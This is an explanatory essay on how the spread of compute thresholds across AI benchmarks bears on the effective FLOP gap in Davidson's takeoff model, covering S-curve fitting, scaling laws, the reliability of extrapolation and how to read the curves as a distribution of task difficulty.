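# The spread of compute thresholds across AI benchmarks as evidence on how task difficulty is distributed

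## What a compute threshold is and why the spread matters

Developers train modern AI systems by having a computer process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the system's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Systems trained with more computation have generally been more capable. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation at which AI models become able to do a particular task or reach a particular score on a test. Thresholds differ from task to task, and nobody knows by how much. If they are close together, AI that can do all human mental work would arrive soon after AI that can do a fifth of it, but if they are far apart, many years could separate the two.

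Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from Tom Davidson, who studied it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The paper summarises the much longer *Takeoff speeds report*, which contains most of the definitions and calculations.

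### Benchmarks, compute and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare models on equal terms. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions with four possible answers each, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, and Google's much larger PaLM took about 3 × 10²⁴. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and 2 OOMs are a factor of 100. PaLM used about 300,000 times as much compute as GPT-1, or about 5.5 OOMs more.

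A raw count of operations is an imperfect measure because researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of each one. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a fixed reference year, which Davidson sets at 2020. In his illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would count as 10²⁶ effective FLOP.

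A compute threshold is the effective compute at which models reach a given score on a benchmark or become able to do a task. Suppose models reach 90% on a spelling test at 10²² effective FLOP and 90% on a law exam at 10²⁵. The two thresholds are then 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) apart. A threshold depends on the score chosen, since models would reach 60% on the law exam with less effective compute.

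Because the unit refers to 2020 algorithms, better algorithms leave thresholds fixed and move newer models further up the scale. This is a simplification, because a technique that improves models' mathematics but not their prose would bring them closer to the mathematics threshold only, and a single multiplier for better algorithms can't capture that.

### The landscape and the tide

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) observed that machines had become able to do more as researchers gained computing power. In computer vision, a machine running 1 million instructions per second could follow a white line, one running 100 million could follow a road, and one running 10 billion could pick out objects in a cluttered scene. The usual picture of the problem also comes from Moravec, who imagined human abilities as a landscape. Arithmetic and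 rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and physical movement and social interaction on the peaks. Computer performance is water that slowly floods the land, starting with the jobs of human calculators and record clerks.

Davidson applies Moravec's image to training compute rather than to the speed of the machine that runs a program. The height of the water is the effective compute of the largest training run so far, and the altitude of each piece of land is the compute threshold of the task there. Each task's area represents its economic value and is proportional to what people earned doing it in 2020, so an hour of a surgeon's decisions covers more ground than an hour of data entry.

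The landscape includes only cognitive tasks, which Davidson defines as anything that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak therefore counts, but turning the wrench does not. A task is under water once AI can "readily" do it, meaning that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary adjustments and could do so within a year.

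The effective FLOP gap is the increase in effective FLOP needed to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, from 10³² effective FLOP to 10³⁶ in his central scenario. He considers anything from about 1 OOM (a factor of 10) to about 8 OOMs (a factor of 100 million) plausible.

He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A 5% starting point might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He roughly estimates that AI doing 20% of the work would add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

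### Smooth slopes or a plateau

Two sets of tasks can include the same easy tasks and still differ greatly in how quickly AI becomes able to do the rest as effective compute grows. If the tasks' compute thresholds are spread smoothly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do a few more of them. If most of the thresholds fall within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, AI can do few new tasks for a long time, and then becomes able to do nearly all of them over one or two tenfold increases.

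Suppose the share of cognitive work AI can do rises evenly from 20% to 100% with each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. If the gap is 8 OOMs, each OOM adds 10 percentage points. If the gap is 1 OOM, a single tenfold increase adds the remaining 80. Clustered thresholds can therefore produce this rapid change without a sudden leap in AI capability. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but very steep.

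*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a number between 0 and 1 to represent how gradually automation proceeds as training runs grow. At 0, AI automates nothing until it can do everything, and at 1, automation advances steadily. *GATE* sets the number to 0.52 and gives it a broad range because the evidence for it is weak.

There are reasons to expect either a wide or a narrow spread. In favour of a wide spread, the *Takeoff speeds report* lists many ways in which some tasks are much easier for AI than others. Some kinds of work have plentiful training data while others have hardly any, some answers are easy to check, and driving requires more reliability than drafting an email.

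The argument for clustering starts from the difficulty of automating half a job. In Davidson's toy example, there are 100 elementary tasks, each job requires 90 of them, and AI is no practical help in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the tasks in random order, humans do all of a typical job until AI can do about 89 of the 100. AI then becomes useful in nearly all jobs at about the same time. Even if the thresholds for elementary tasks were spread evenly over 8 orders of magnitude of compute, jobs would go from first useful help to full automation within about the last order of magnitude. So the compute threshold for a whole job may be a poor guide to the thresholds for its component tasks, and vice versa.

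The gap between the 20% and 100% thresholds also doesn't show how task difficulty is distributed between them. Suppose AI could do 95% of cognitive work with 1 OOM more compute than the 20% threshold, but needed another 3 OOMs for the last 5%. The gap would be 4 OOMs, the same as if difficulty were spread evenly, but AI could do at least 95% of the work throughout the last 3 OOMs. Davidson had to assume some distribution for his model, and *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that he interpolated the thresholds between 20% and 100%.

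The shape of the distribution of task difficulty could affect wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, place tasks "in compute space", from adding numbers in a spreadsheet to walking over uneven ground, according to the compute needed to carry them out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can. Davidson instead measures the compute needed to train a model that can do a task, but the logic is similar. In Korinek and Suh's model, if task difficulty has an upper limit, automation reaches every task within a finite time and wages collapse. If there is no limit and enough work always remains in the tail of very hard tasks, wages may rise forever. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make human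 labour scarce again.

### How long the water takes to rise

The size of the gap becomes a length of time once we know how fast effective compute grows:

years to cross = effective FLOP gap (in OOMs) ÷ yearly growth of effective compute (in OOMs per year)

That growth comes from spending on the largest training run, the number of FLOP per dollar, and the efficiency of algorithms. Effective compute is the product of these three factors, so their continuous growth rates add. The *Takeoff speeds report* takes its first figures from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which each factor initially grows at about 28% a year. The rates add up to 84%, which multiplies effective compute by about 2.3 every year, or 0.36 OOMs. At that pace, a gap of 4 OOMs takes about 11 years to close. Later in Cotra's forecast, spending reaches a ceiling and grows at only 3% a year. The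 total then falls to 59%, or 0.26 OOMs a year, and the same gap takes about 15 years.

These growth rates are old projections, and the formula works with any others. The table applies it to both ends and the middle of Davidson's range, and adds a third growth rate of tenfold a year purely for illustration.

| Effective FLOP gap | 0.26 OOMs a year | 0.36 OOMs a year | 1 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
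| 1 OOM | 4 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 4 OOMs | 15 years | 11 years | 4 years |
| 8 OOMs | 31 years | 22 years | 8 years |

Uncertainty about the size of the gap affects the time estimate more than uncertainty about which of Cotra's two rates applies. Widening the gap from 1 order of magnitude to 8 multiplies the time by eight, while switching from her faster rate to her slower one adds about 40%.

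All these figures leave out AI speeding up its own development. AI that can do 20% or 50% of cognitive work can presumably do some of the work of designing chips and improving algorithms, and effective compute would then grow faster as AI becomes more capable. Davidson includes this feedback in his Full Takeoff Model, which simulates the economy and AI research. With his best-guess inputs, including the gap of 4 OOMs, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without AI's help and about 5 with it. When he ran the simulation thousands of times with inputs drawn from his ranges, the median was about 3 years, partly because the median gap in those runs was only 3.3 OOMs.

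If full automation needs 10³⁶ effective FLOP regardless of the gap, a wider gap lengthens the period of partial automation by making it start earlier. With a gap of 4 OOMs, AI can do 20% of cognitive work at 10³² effective FLOP. With a gap of 6 OOMs, it can do so at 10³⁰, which at 0.36 OOMs a year comes about five and a half years earlier. In Davidson's full model, partly capable AI also starts helping with research sooner, so he concludes that a wider gap makes the transition slower but brings full automation earlier. Someone who learns that thresholds are widely spread should therefore expect more warning, but not necessarily more time before AI can do everything.

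### What benchmarks are supposed to contribute

To measure how much effective compute an AI needs to do a paid task, researchers would need a series of models of known effective compute and a record of which ones could do the task well enough to be worth using. Benchmarks come closer to such a record than most other evidence, because developers run the same tests on one model after another. A researcher can plot the scores against compute, find or extrapolate the point at which each benchmark reaches a high score, and treat the distances between those points as a sample of how much compute requirements vary across tasks. In an early extrapolation from GPT-3's results, the easiest and hardest benchmarks were roughly 4 to 5 OOMs apart, though the tests may not resemble paid work.

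Davidson's other evidence is less direct. Comparisons of brain size among humans and animals suggested a gap of about 2 OOMs, and the possibility that harder tasks require training on much longer stretches of activity suggested more than 5. He gives none of these arguments much weight. The *Takeoff speeds report* ranks the gap second among the inputs that are both very important and very uncertain, behind the compute needed for full automation.

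## Fitting an S-curve to benchmark scores against training compute

To turn benchmark results into a compute threshold, a researcher rescales the scores, chooses a measure of compute, fits a curve to the points, and reads off the compute at which the curve reaches a chosen score. The choices made in these steps can move the threshold by an order of magnitude or more.

### From raw scores to a threshold

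Raw scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, because random guessing earns far more on a multiple-choice test than on one with open answers. Researchers therefore rescale each score so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means the best possible result:

rescaled score = (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (best possible score − guessing score)

On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 62.5% rescales to 50% if the best possible score is 100%. Saturation, at 90% on the new scale, corresponds to a raw score of 92.5%.

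Both ends of the scale need an estimate. For the lower end, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained ten tiny models with under 10¹⁷ FLOP each and averaged their scores. The upper end is harder to estimate because many benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions that keep even an excellent model below 100%. A model that gets 88% on MMLU has a rescaled score of 84% if the best possible score is 100%. If the best possible score is 95%, its rescaled score is 90% and it has saturated the benchmark. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used a ceiling of 80% for MMLU, and no model in their data scored higher. With that ceiling, a model would saturate the benchmark at a raw score of 74.5%.

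The horizontal axis is the base-10 logarithm of compute, so each unit is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Raw training compute is the easiest quantity to obtain, but it distorts the curve when the models come from different years. If a developer trains one model with 10²³ FLOP and a later one with 10²⁵, using algorithms that have become ten times as efficient, the models are 2 OOMs apart in raw compute but 3 OOMs apart in effective compute. A curve fitted against raw compute would spread the improvement over 2 OOMs instead of 3, making it one and a half times too steep. Researchers can avoid this by training all the models themselves with the same methods, as Krajewski and colleagues did, or by correcting for better algorithms.

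The usual curve is the logistic function:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(c − m)))

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of compute, m is the midpoint and k is the slope. At c = m the exponent is zero and the score is 50%. The score approaches 0% when c is far below m and 100% when c is far above it. Near the midpoint, the score rises by about 25 × k percentage points per order of magnitude of compute.

Solving the formula for c gives the threshold for any score s:

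c = m + ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ k

At a score of 90%, s ÷ (1 − s) is 9, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the saturation point is at m + 2.2/k. The curve is symmetrical, so it passes 10% at m − 2.2/k, and the rise from 10% to 90% spans 4.4/k OOMs.

| Slope k | From the midpoint to 90% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 OOMs | 8.8 OOMs |
| 1 | 2.2 OOMs | 4.4 OOMs |
| 2 | 1.1 OOMs | 2.2 OOMs |
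| 4 | 0.5 OOMs | 1.1 OOMs |

Fitting the curve means finding the m and k that bring it closest to the measured scores. Two models are enough to determine both. If one scores 20% at 10²² FLOP and another scores 50% at 10²⁴, then m is 24, k is about 0.69, and the 90% threshold is about 10²⁷·². With so few points, small errors in the scores can shift the threshold substantially. If the smaller model had scored 17% instead of 20%, k would be 0.79 and the threshold would fall to about 10²⁶·⁸, or 2.5 times less compute.

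### Going through loss

Two models trained with the same compute can differ in quality because their developers divided it differently between model size and training data. A common correction replaces compute with loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. Some loss would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers can fit benchmark scores to the rest, called the reducible loss, and then use a scaling law to convert it back into compute.

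The standard scaling law comes from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. For a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and D tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), it gives:

reducible loss = 406.4 × N^−0.34 + 410.7 × D^−0.28

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and has a calculated reducible loss of 0.31. A model with about 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens would reach that loss with only 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-3 goes at 1.1 × 10²³ on the compute axis. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) calls this "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach a model's loss with the best split between size and data.

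Lowering the loss takes a lot of compute. Halving the first term of the formula requires multiplying N by 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, and halving the second requires multiplying D by 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9. Compute is proportional to N × D, so halving both terms raises it about 91-fold, or just under 2 OOMs. Gundlach and colleagues use a simpler version in which loss depends only on compute, C, as 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7, where 1.7 is the irreducible part. In that version, halving the reducible loss takes 1.9 OOMs of compute.

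The distance between thresholds depends on the exponent in the scaling law. If reducible loss is proportional to C^−a, the thresholds of two benchmarks that models saturate at reducible losses L₁ and L₂ are log₁₀(L₁/L₂) ÷ a OOMs apart. Suppose models saturate an easy benchmark at a reducible loss of 0.4 and a hard one at 0.2. The two thresholds are 1.9 OOMs apart with the exponent of 0.155, and 5.3 OOMs apart with the exponent of 0.057 from an earlier law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020.

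Under the steeper law, getting from one loss to the next takes less compute, so every distance between thresholds shrinks by a factor of 2.7 and every slope grows by the same factor, although each model's loss and score are the same in both calculations. When Lukas Finnveden, who made the early extrapolation from GPT-3's results, later switched his benchmarks from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's, his curves predicted faster progress even before he added new data. Estimates of the spread in OOMs are therefore comparable only if they use the same scaling law.

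The compute distance between two benchmarks also depends on the irreducible loss. Suppose they saturate at total losses of 2.1 and 1.9. Subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.7 leaves 0.4 and 0.2, which puts the benchmarks 1.9 OOMs of compute apart. If the irreducible loss were 1.6, the remainders would be 0.5 and 0.3, and the distance would shrink to 1.4 OOMs.

Some researchers model the score as an S-curve in the loss itself rather than in its logarithm. More compute can lower the reducible loss only to zero, and the fitted score at that point may still be below 90%, in which case there is no compute threshold. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the loss on each benchmark's correct answers. It adds an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to every fit, because the small models sometimes scored too poorly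 to determine the top of the curve.

### How well the curves predict larger models

Researchers can test the method by hiding the results of the largest models, fitting a curve to the others, and comparing its predictions with the hidden scores. David Owen of the research organisation Epoch AI did this with data on 36 model sizes from 11 model families, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. He tested predictions of average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. The mean error was 6 percentage points for predictions one order of magnitude of compute beyond the models in the fit.

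The effect of a score error on a compute threshold depends on where on the curve the error falls. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, if the fit predicts 50% and the true score is 44%, the midpoint is off by about a quarter of an OOM. If the fit predicts 90% and the true score is 84%, the saturation point comes about half an OOM later than predicted, and if the true score is 96%, it comes about a full OOM earlier. The same six-point error shifts the threshold more near the top because the curve is flatter there.

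Owen's forecast shows uncertainty of this size. He estimated that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, which he treats as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, and gave them about a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶, about 0.9 OOMs higher.

Scores on single tasks are harder to predict than averages across tasks. The prediction error was below 10% for over half of the individual BIG-Bench tasks but much larger for some, especially those with multiple-choice scoring. This makes the spread of thresholds hard to measure, because the estimate depends most on the easiest and hardest tasks, and an outlier may be a task whose curve fitted badly.

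Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores on individual benchmarks over a longer range of compute. They trained 16 small models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion. The larger models took roughly 2 OOMs more compute than the largest of the small ones. The average error was about 4 points, but it varied greatly between benchmarks. On MMLU the predictions were within 1 point. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the fit predicted 51.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 61.9%. The average excludes two benchmarks that the researchers left out because the small models' scores on them did not rise steadily with scale.

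Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, skipped loss and fitted accuracy directly to training FLOP. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Their curve has two fitted numbers, A and α:

−log(score) = A ÷ C^α

An S-curve fitted to the scores of models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP was used to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 points, though it was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In a comparison of methods across the benchmarks, fitting scores directly to compute gave an average error of 1.5 points, while predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss gave errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points. The difference was attributed to the second stage amplifying errors from the first.

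Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite for MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Predicting scores through loss worked better than predicting them directly from compute. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Krajewski and colleagues predicted less than 1 OOM ahead, and in this test kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed. Bhagia and colleagues predicted about 2 OOMs ahead, for models trained on far more text than Chinchilla's law recommends for their size. Going through loss may be worth the extra errors it adds when developers divide compute differently between model size and training text.

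Predictions over more than about 2 OOMs have little support. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests forecasts of how often models solve problems within a given number of attempts. For 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts were reliable only if the largest model in the fit was within about 2 OOMs of the target. For 10,000 attempts, the limit was about 1.5 OOMs. With a slope of 1, saturation is 2.2 OOMs above the midpoint. If the best model has just reached 50% on such a benchmark, the saturation point is therefore at or beyond the edge of the range these tests support.

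Extrapolating over smaller increases in compute has also had mixed results. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) cite Lourie and colleagues' earlier finding that only a minority of curves for individual tasks extrapolate reliably. They propose replacing compute with measures of how well a model predicts each step of an expert's solution. This roughly halved the forecasting error over an 18-fold increase in compute.

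### When the smallest models score near zero

An S-curve is hard to extrapolate when the models it is fitted to show no progress, as is often the case for small models on hard benchmarks. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied Delphi, a family of language models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, these models score near zero until about 10²² FLOP, and the largest scores 25.9%. A standard S-curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP missed that score by 13 points. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP, one order of magnitude below the largest model, still left an error of 12 points. Owen's average error over the same distance was half as large, but on his benchmarks some models already scored well above chance.

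They dealt with this by making the benchmark gradually easier. They let a stronger model, which was given the worked solution, influence the small model's choice of each word by varying amounts. More help shifted the S-curve to the left, so models that scored nothing on the original test produced usable scores. They fitted one curve to compute and help together, then set the help to zero. Fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the curve predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, an extrapolation of 3 OOMs. This was a large improvement, but the largest model was still on the lower part of the curve, so the result doesn't show that the method could find where scores saturate.

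### Straight lines and S-curves below the halfway point

Even usable scores from the lower half of a curve barely constrain how it bends at the top. For a benchmark with a midpoint at 10²⁵ FLOP and a slope of 1, the S-curve passes through about 27% at 10²⁴, 38% at 10²⁴·⁵ and 50% at 10²⁵. A straight line through the first and last points gives 38.4% in the middle, against 37.8% on the S-curve. A benchmark with a few hundred questions could not detect a difference that small. But the line reaches 95% at about 10²⁶·⁹ and the S-curve at about 10²⁷·⁹, so the two thresholds differ by a factor of 10.

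The same problem appears in recent experiments with reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever led a model to correct answers on the problems it attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a language model on maths problems alone and, in a separate run, on a mixture of maths and code. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of compute. In the range used for fitting, both explained more than 99% of the variation on average, and they were often nearly indistinguishable.

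Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to almost twice the compute. The maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the average score of the run with maths and code levelled off and followed the S-curve. The choice of curve therefore mattered even over about 0.3 OOMs, and neither curve fit both runs. The researchers also explain mathematically why the two curves are similar. Under their assumptions about how this training works, both approximate the same process over a limited range, with an error that grows as the square of the range.

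An S-curve fit is much more reliable once scores have begun to level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) fitted an S-curve with an adjustable ceiling to a reinforcement learning run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Fitting the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at a pass rate of 64.5%, and the run did level off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave the same ceiling.

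They also tried a power law, in which the distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same proportion each time compute doubles. It put the ceiling at 100% with the longer range of data and 74% with the shorter one. But the S-curve had a considerable advantage here, because its fitted midpoint was at about 11,000 GPU-hours. By 50,000 GPU-hours, the run had made more than 90% of its eventual gain, so the data already showed roughly where the ceiling was. A curve fitted to a benchmark that models have only half solved lacks this advantage.

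The horizontal axis of these reinforcement learning curves also differs from the rest, because it counts only the compute spent on reinforcement learning after the model's initial training on text. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took only 3.75% as much compute as its initial training. On an axis of total training compute, that is a step of less than 0.02 OOMs, so benchmarks that respond to reinforcement learning would appear to have extremely steep curves.

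### Which S-curve, and whether to use one at all

The estimated compute at which a benchmark saturates depends on which S-curve is fitted. In the logistic curve, the climb from 50% to 90% takes as many OOMs as the climb from 10% to 50%. In the two-parameter curve of Krajewski and colleagues, it takes 1.57 times as many. If models took 2 OOMs to get from 10% to 50%, the logistic curve puts saturation, taken here as 90%, 2 OOMs past the midpoint, and the other curve puts it 3.1 OOMs past, a difference in compute of about 14-fold. Yet if the two curves agree at 10% and 50%, they are never more than about 3.5 points apart in between.

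Even very clean data may not distinguish between such curves. *EdgeBench* (2026), from a team at ByteDance, recorded how AI agents' average score across many long tasks rose over 12 hours or more of work. The axis is working time rather than training compute, but the fitting problem is the same. Four S-shaped curves, including the logistic curve and the one Krajewski and colleagues use, fit almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.39 to 0.40 points on a 100-point scale. A straight line fit clearly worse, with an error of 0.72.

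Ethan Caballero, who developed an alternative called the broken neural scaling law, argues that S-curves of this kind don't extrapolate accurately. His formula joins several power laws smoothly, so on a graph with logarithmic scales it looks like straight segments with rounded corners. The logistic curve is symmetrical, so the rate at which scores rise above random guessing determines the rate at which they approach the ceiling. A broken power law doesn't assume symmetry, so the data can determine each segment separately.

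Finnveden replied that, to a first approximation, this would mean plotting the logarithm of the remaining distance to the ceiling, finding the last stretch of points that form a straight line, and extending it. He worried that benchmark scores were too noisy to fit a line to the last few points. He suggested fitting a power law only to models that score above about 50%. That would treat progress in the lower half as uninformative about progress in the upper half, which he found plausible.

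If the upper half of an S-curve can't be inferred from the lower half, a benchmark that models have only half solved has no measurable saturation point. For example, if the error rate halves with each order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute after the midpoint, models go from 50% to 90% in 2.3 OOMs. If it falls by only a third with each OOM, the same climb takes 4 OOMs, and scores below 50% could not distinguish the two cases.

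Krajewski and colleagues tested the broken power law against their own curve on the same models. The broken power law has six adjustable parameters, while their curve has two. It fitted the known scores more closely, with an average error of 0.7 points against 1.1, but predicted the larger models' scores slightly worse, with an error of 2.0 points against 1.5. Each curve predicted better on six of the twelve benchmarks. The extra parameters therefore didn't improve short-range predictions overall. But the largest models used at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, so we can't tell from this test which curve would better locate a saturation point several orders of magnitude away.

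## Reading S-curves as a distribution of task difficulty

A fitted S-curve gives the compute at which models reach a given score. We can also use it to infer how much the benchmark's questions differ in difficulty, but this requires an assumption about how models come to solve each question.

### The score curve as a cumulative distribution

Suppose every item (a single question or problem) has a fixed compute threshold, so that models with less compute fail it and models with more solve it. A model's score is then the share of items whose thresholds lie below its compute, and score as a function of compute is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. If models score 30% at 10²² FLOP and 50% at 10²³, a fifth of the items have thresholds between those two amounts.

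The steepness of the curve at any point is the density of thresholds there, or the share of items that become solvable per OOM of compute. On a logistic curve with a slope k of 1, about a quarter of the items have thresholds within the OOM around the midpoint. The within-benchmark spread is the standard deviation of the thresholds, which measures their typical distance from the average. For a logistic curve it is π ÷ (√3 × k), or about 1.81/k OOMs, which gives 1.8 OOMs for a slope of 1 and 0.9 for a slope of 2.

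*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the same idea in terms of the model's ability. A model has a hidden score for that ability, and the benchmark records a success when the score exceeds a threshold set by the task. The score rises smoothly with scale, but the result on a single item jumps from 0 to 1 at one point.

### Spread within and between benchmarks

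Benchmarks also differ from each other, and the distance between their midpoints measures the between-benchmark spread. If a researcher pools the items of several benchmarks and gives each benchmark equal weight, the variance of all the thresholds (the square of their standard deviation) is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within benchmarks + variance of the midpoints

If benchmark A has a midpoint at 10²² FLOP and a slope of 1, and benchmark B has a midpoint at 10²⁵ FLOP and a slope of 2, their thresholds have standard deviations of 1.81 and 0.91 OOMs. The corresponding variances are 3.29 and 0.82, which average 2.06. Each midpoint lies 1.5 OOMs from their mean, which adds a variance of 2.25. The total variance is 4.31, so the pooled standard deviation is about 2.1 OOMs. Looking only at the midpoints would miss almost half of the variance.

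The distance between A and B depends on the score at which one measures it.

| Score | Compute for A | Compute for B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹⁹·⁸ | 10²³·⁹ | 4.1 OOMs |
| 50% | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 3.0 OOMs |
| 90% | 10²⁴·² | 10²⁶·¹ | 1.9 OOMs |
| 99% | 10²⁶·⁶ | 10²⁷·³ | 0.7 OOMs |

The distance shrinks because A has the wider spread. Most of its items are much easier than B's, but its hardest items are about as hard as B's hardest. The curves cross at a score of 99.75%, above which A needs more compute than B.

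The same difficulty affects the effective FLOP gap, which runs from 20% of tasks to all of them. If the pooled items of A and B made up all cognitive work, AI would do 20% of it at about 10²¹·⁶ FLOP. Reaching 90% would take 4.2 OOMs more FLOP, 99% would take 5.5 and 99.9% about 7. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so the full gap would be infinite, and any finite estimate from fitted S-curves depends on which percentage below 100% is chosen as the endpoint.

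### Identical items can produce the same curve

The calculation so far assumes that models switch abruptly from always failing an item to always solving it. Suppose instead that all the items are equally hard and a model's chance of solving each one rises gradually with compute. The benchmark score then equals that chance, and the curve can be as wide as before even though the items don't differ in difficulty.

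Reality could lie in between, with items that differ in difficulty and models that improve gradually on each. If each item's curve has the same shape, the two effects add:

variance of the score curve = variance of item thresholds + variance from gradual improvement

Here an item's threshold is the compute at which models solve it half the time. A benchmark with a slope of 1 has a total variance of 3.29. If the curve for each item has a slope of 2, gradual improvement on individual items accounts for 0.82 of that variance, and the thresholds have a standard deviation of 1.6 OOMs instead of 1.8. If the item curves also have a slope of 1, they account for all the variance, and every item has the same threshold. The figure of 1.81/k, where k is the benchmark's slope, is therefore an upper limit on the spread of thresholds within a benchmark.

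The two explanations have different economic consequences. Suppose a set of tasks has an S-curve with a midpoint at 10²⁴ FLOP and a slope of 1, and employers will use AI for a task only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time. With fixed thresholds, AI becomes usable for a tenth of the tasks at 10²¹·⁸ FLOP and for nine tenths at 10²⁶·² FLOP, so automation takes place over 4.4 OOMs. With identical tasks and gradual improvement, AI becomes usable for all the tasks at once, at 10²⁶·² FLOP.

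METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that a model's chance of completing a task roughly follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. To explain this, Jacob Hilton derives an S-curve from very simple assumptions in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. In a Bradley–Terry model of a contest, the odds of winning are the ratio of the two competitors' strengths.

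His starting point is that a long task is more likely than a short one to contain a very hard subtask. He treats the hardest subtask as the difficulty of the whole task. A task has n_T subtasks, whose difficulties are random draws from a single distribution, the same for every task. The model gets n_M draws from that distribution, and it completes the task if its highest number beats the task's highest number. Each of the n_M + n_T draws is equally likely to be the highest of all, so:

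probability of success = n_M ÷ (n_M + n_T)

The success rate is exactly a logistic function of the natural logarithm of n_M, with a slope of 1, whatever the shape of the difficulty distribution. A model with as many draws as the task succeeds half the time, one with twice as many succeeds two thirds of the time, and one with nine times as many succeeds 90% of the time. If n_M were proportional to training compute, the success rate on tasks that all have the same number of subtasks would rise from 10% to 90% over an 81-fold increase in compute, or 1.9 OOMs.

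Tasks in this model still differ, because some happen to contain a harder subtask than others. If the model draws afresh on each attempt, half of the curve's variance comes from differences between tasks and half from luck in the model's draws. A fit that treated the whole width as task difficulty would then overstate the standard deviation of task difficulty by about 40%.

Hilton tested the derivation on METR's data, using task length as a proxy for the number of subtasks, n_T. The model predicts a slope of about 1 for every AI system, and the fitted slopes for 14 systems from GPT-2 to o1 ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Most were a little below 1, which he attributes to task length being a noisy measure of n_T, since noise on the horizontal axis flattens an S-curve. Errors in estimates of training compute would also flatten benchmark curves, and a researcher would mistake this for a wider spread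 of difficulty.

Hilton was responding to Toby Ord, who treats a long task as a chain of equally hard steps. If a model completes each step with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ, which also looks roughly like an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of n. Hilton points out that Ord's account leaves out models' ability to recover from small errors, and that his own leaves out failures on subtasks other than the hardest. Ord regards his account as a null hypothesis and expects something better to replace it. Both accounts describe how success varies with task length, so they don't establish how success on one task rises with training compute. But they show that an S-curve can appear without any systematic difference in difficulty between subtasks.

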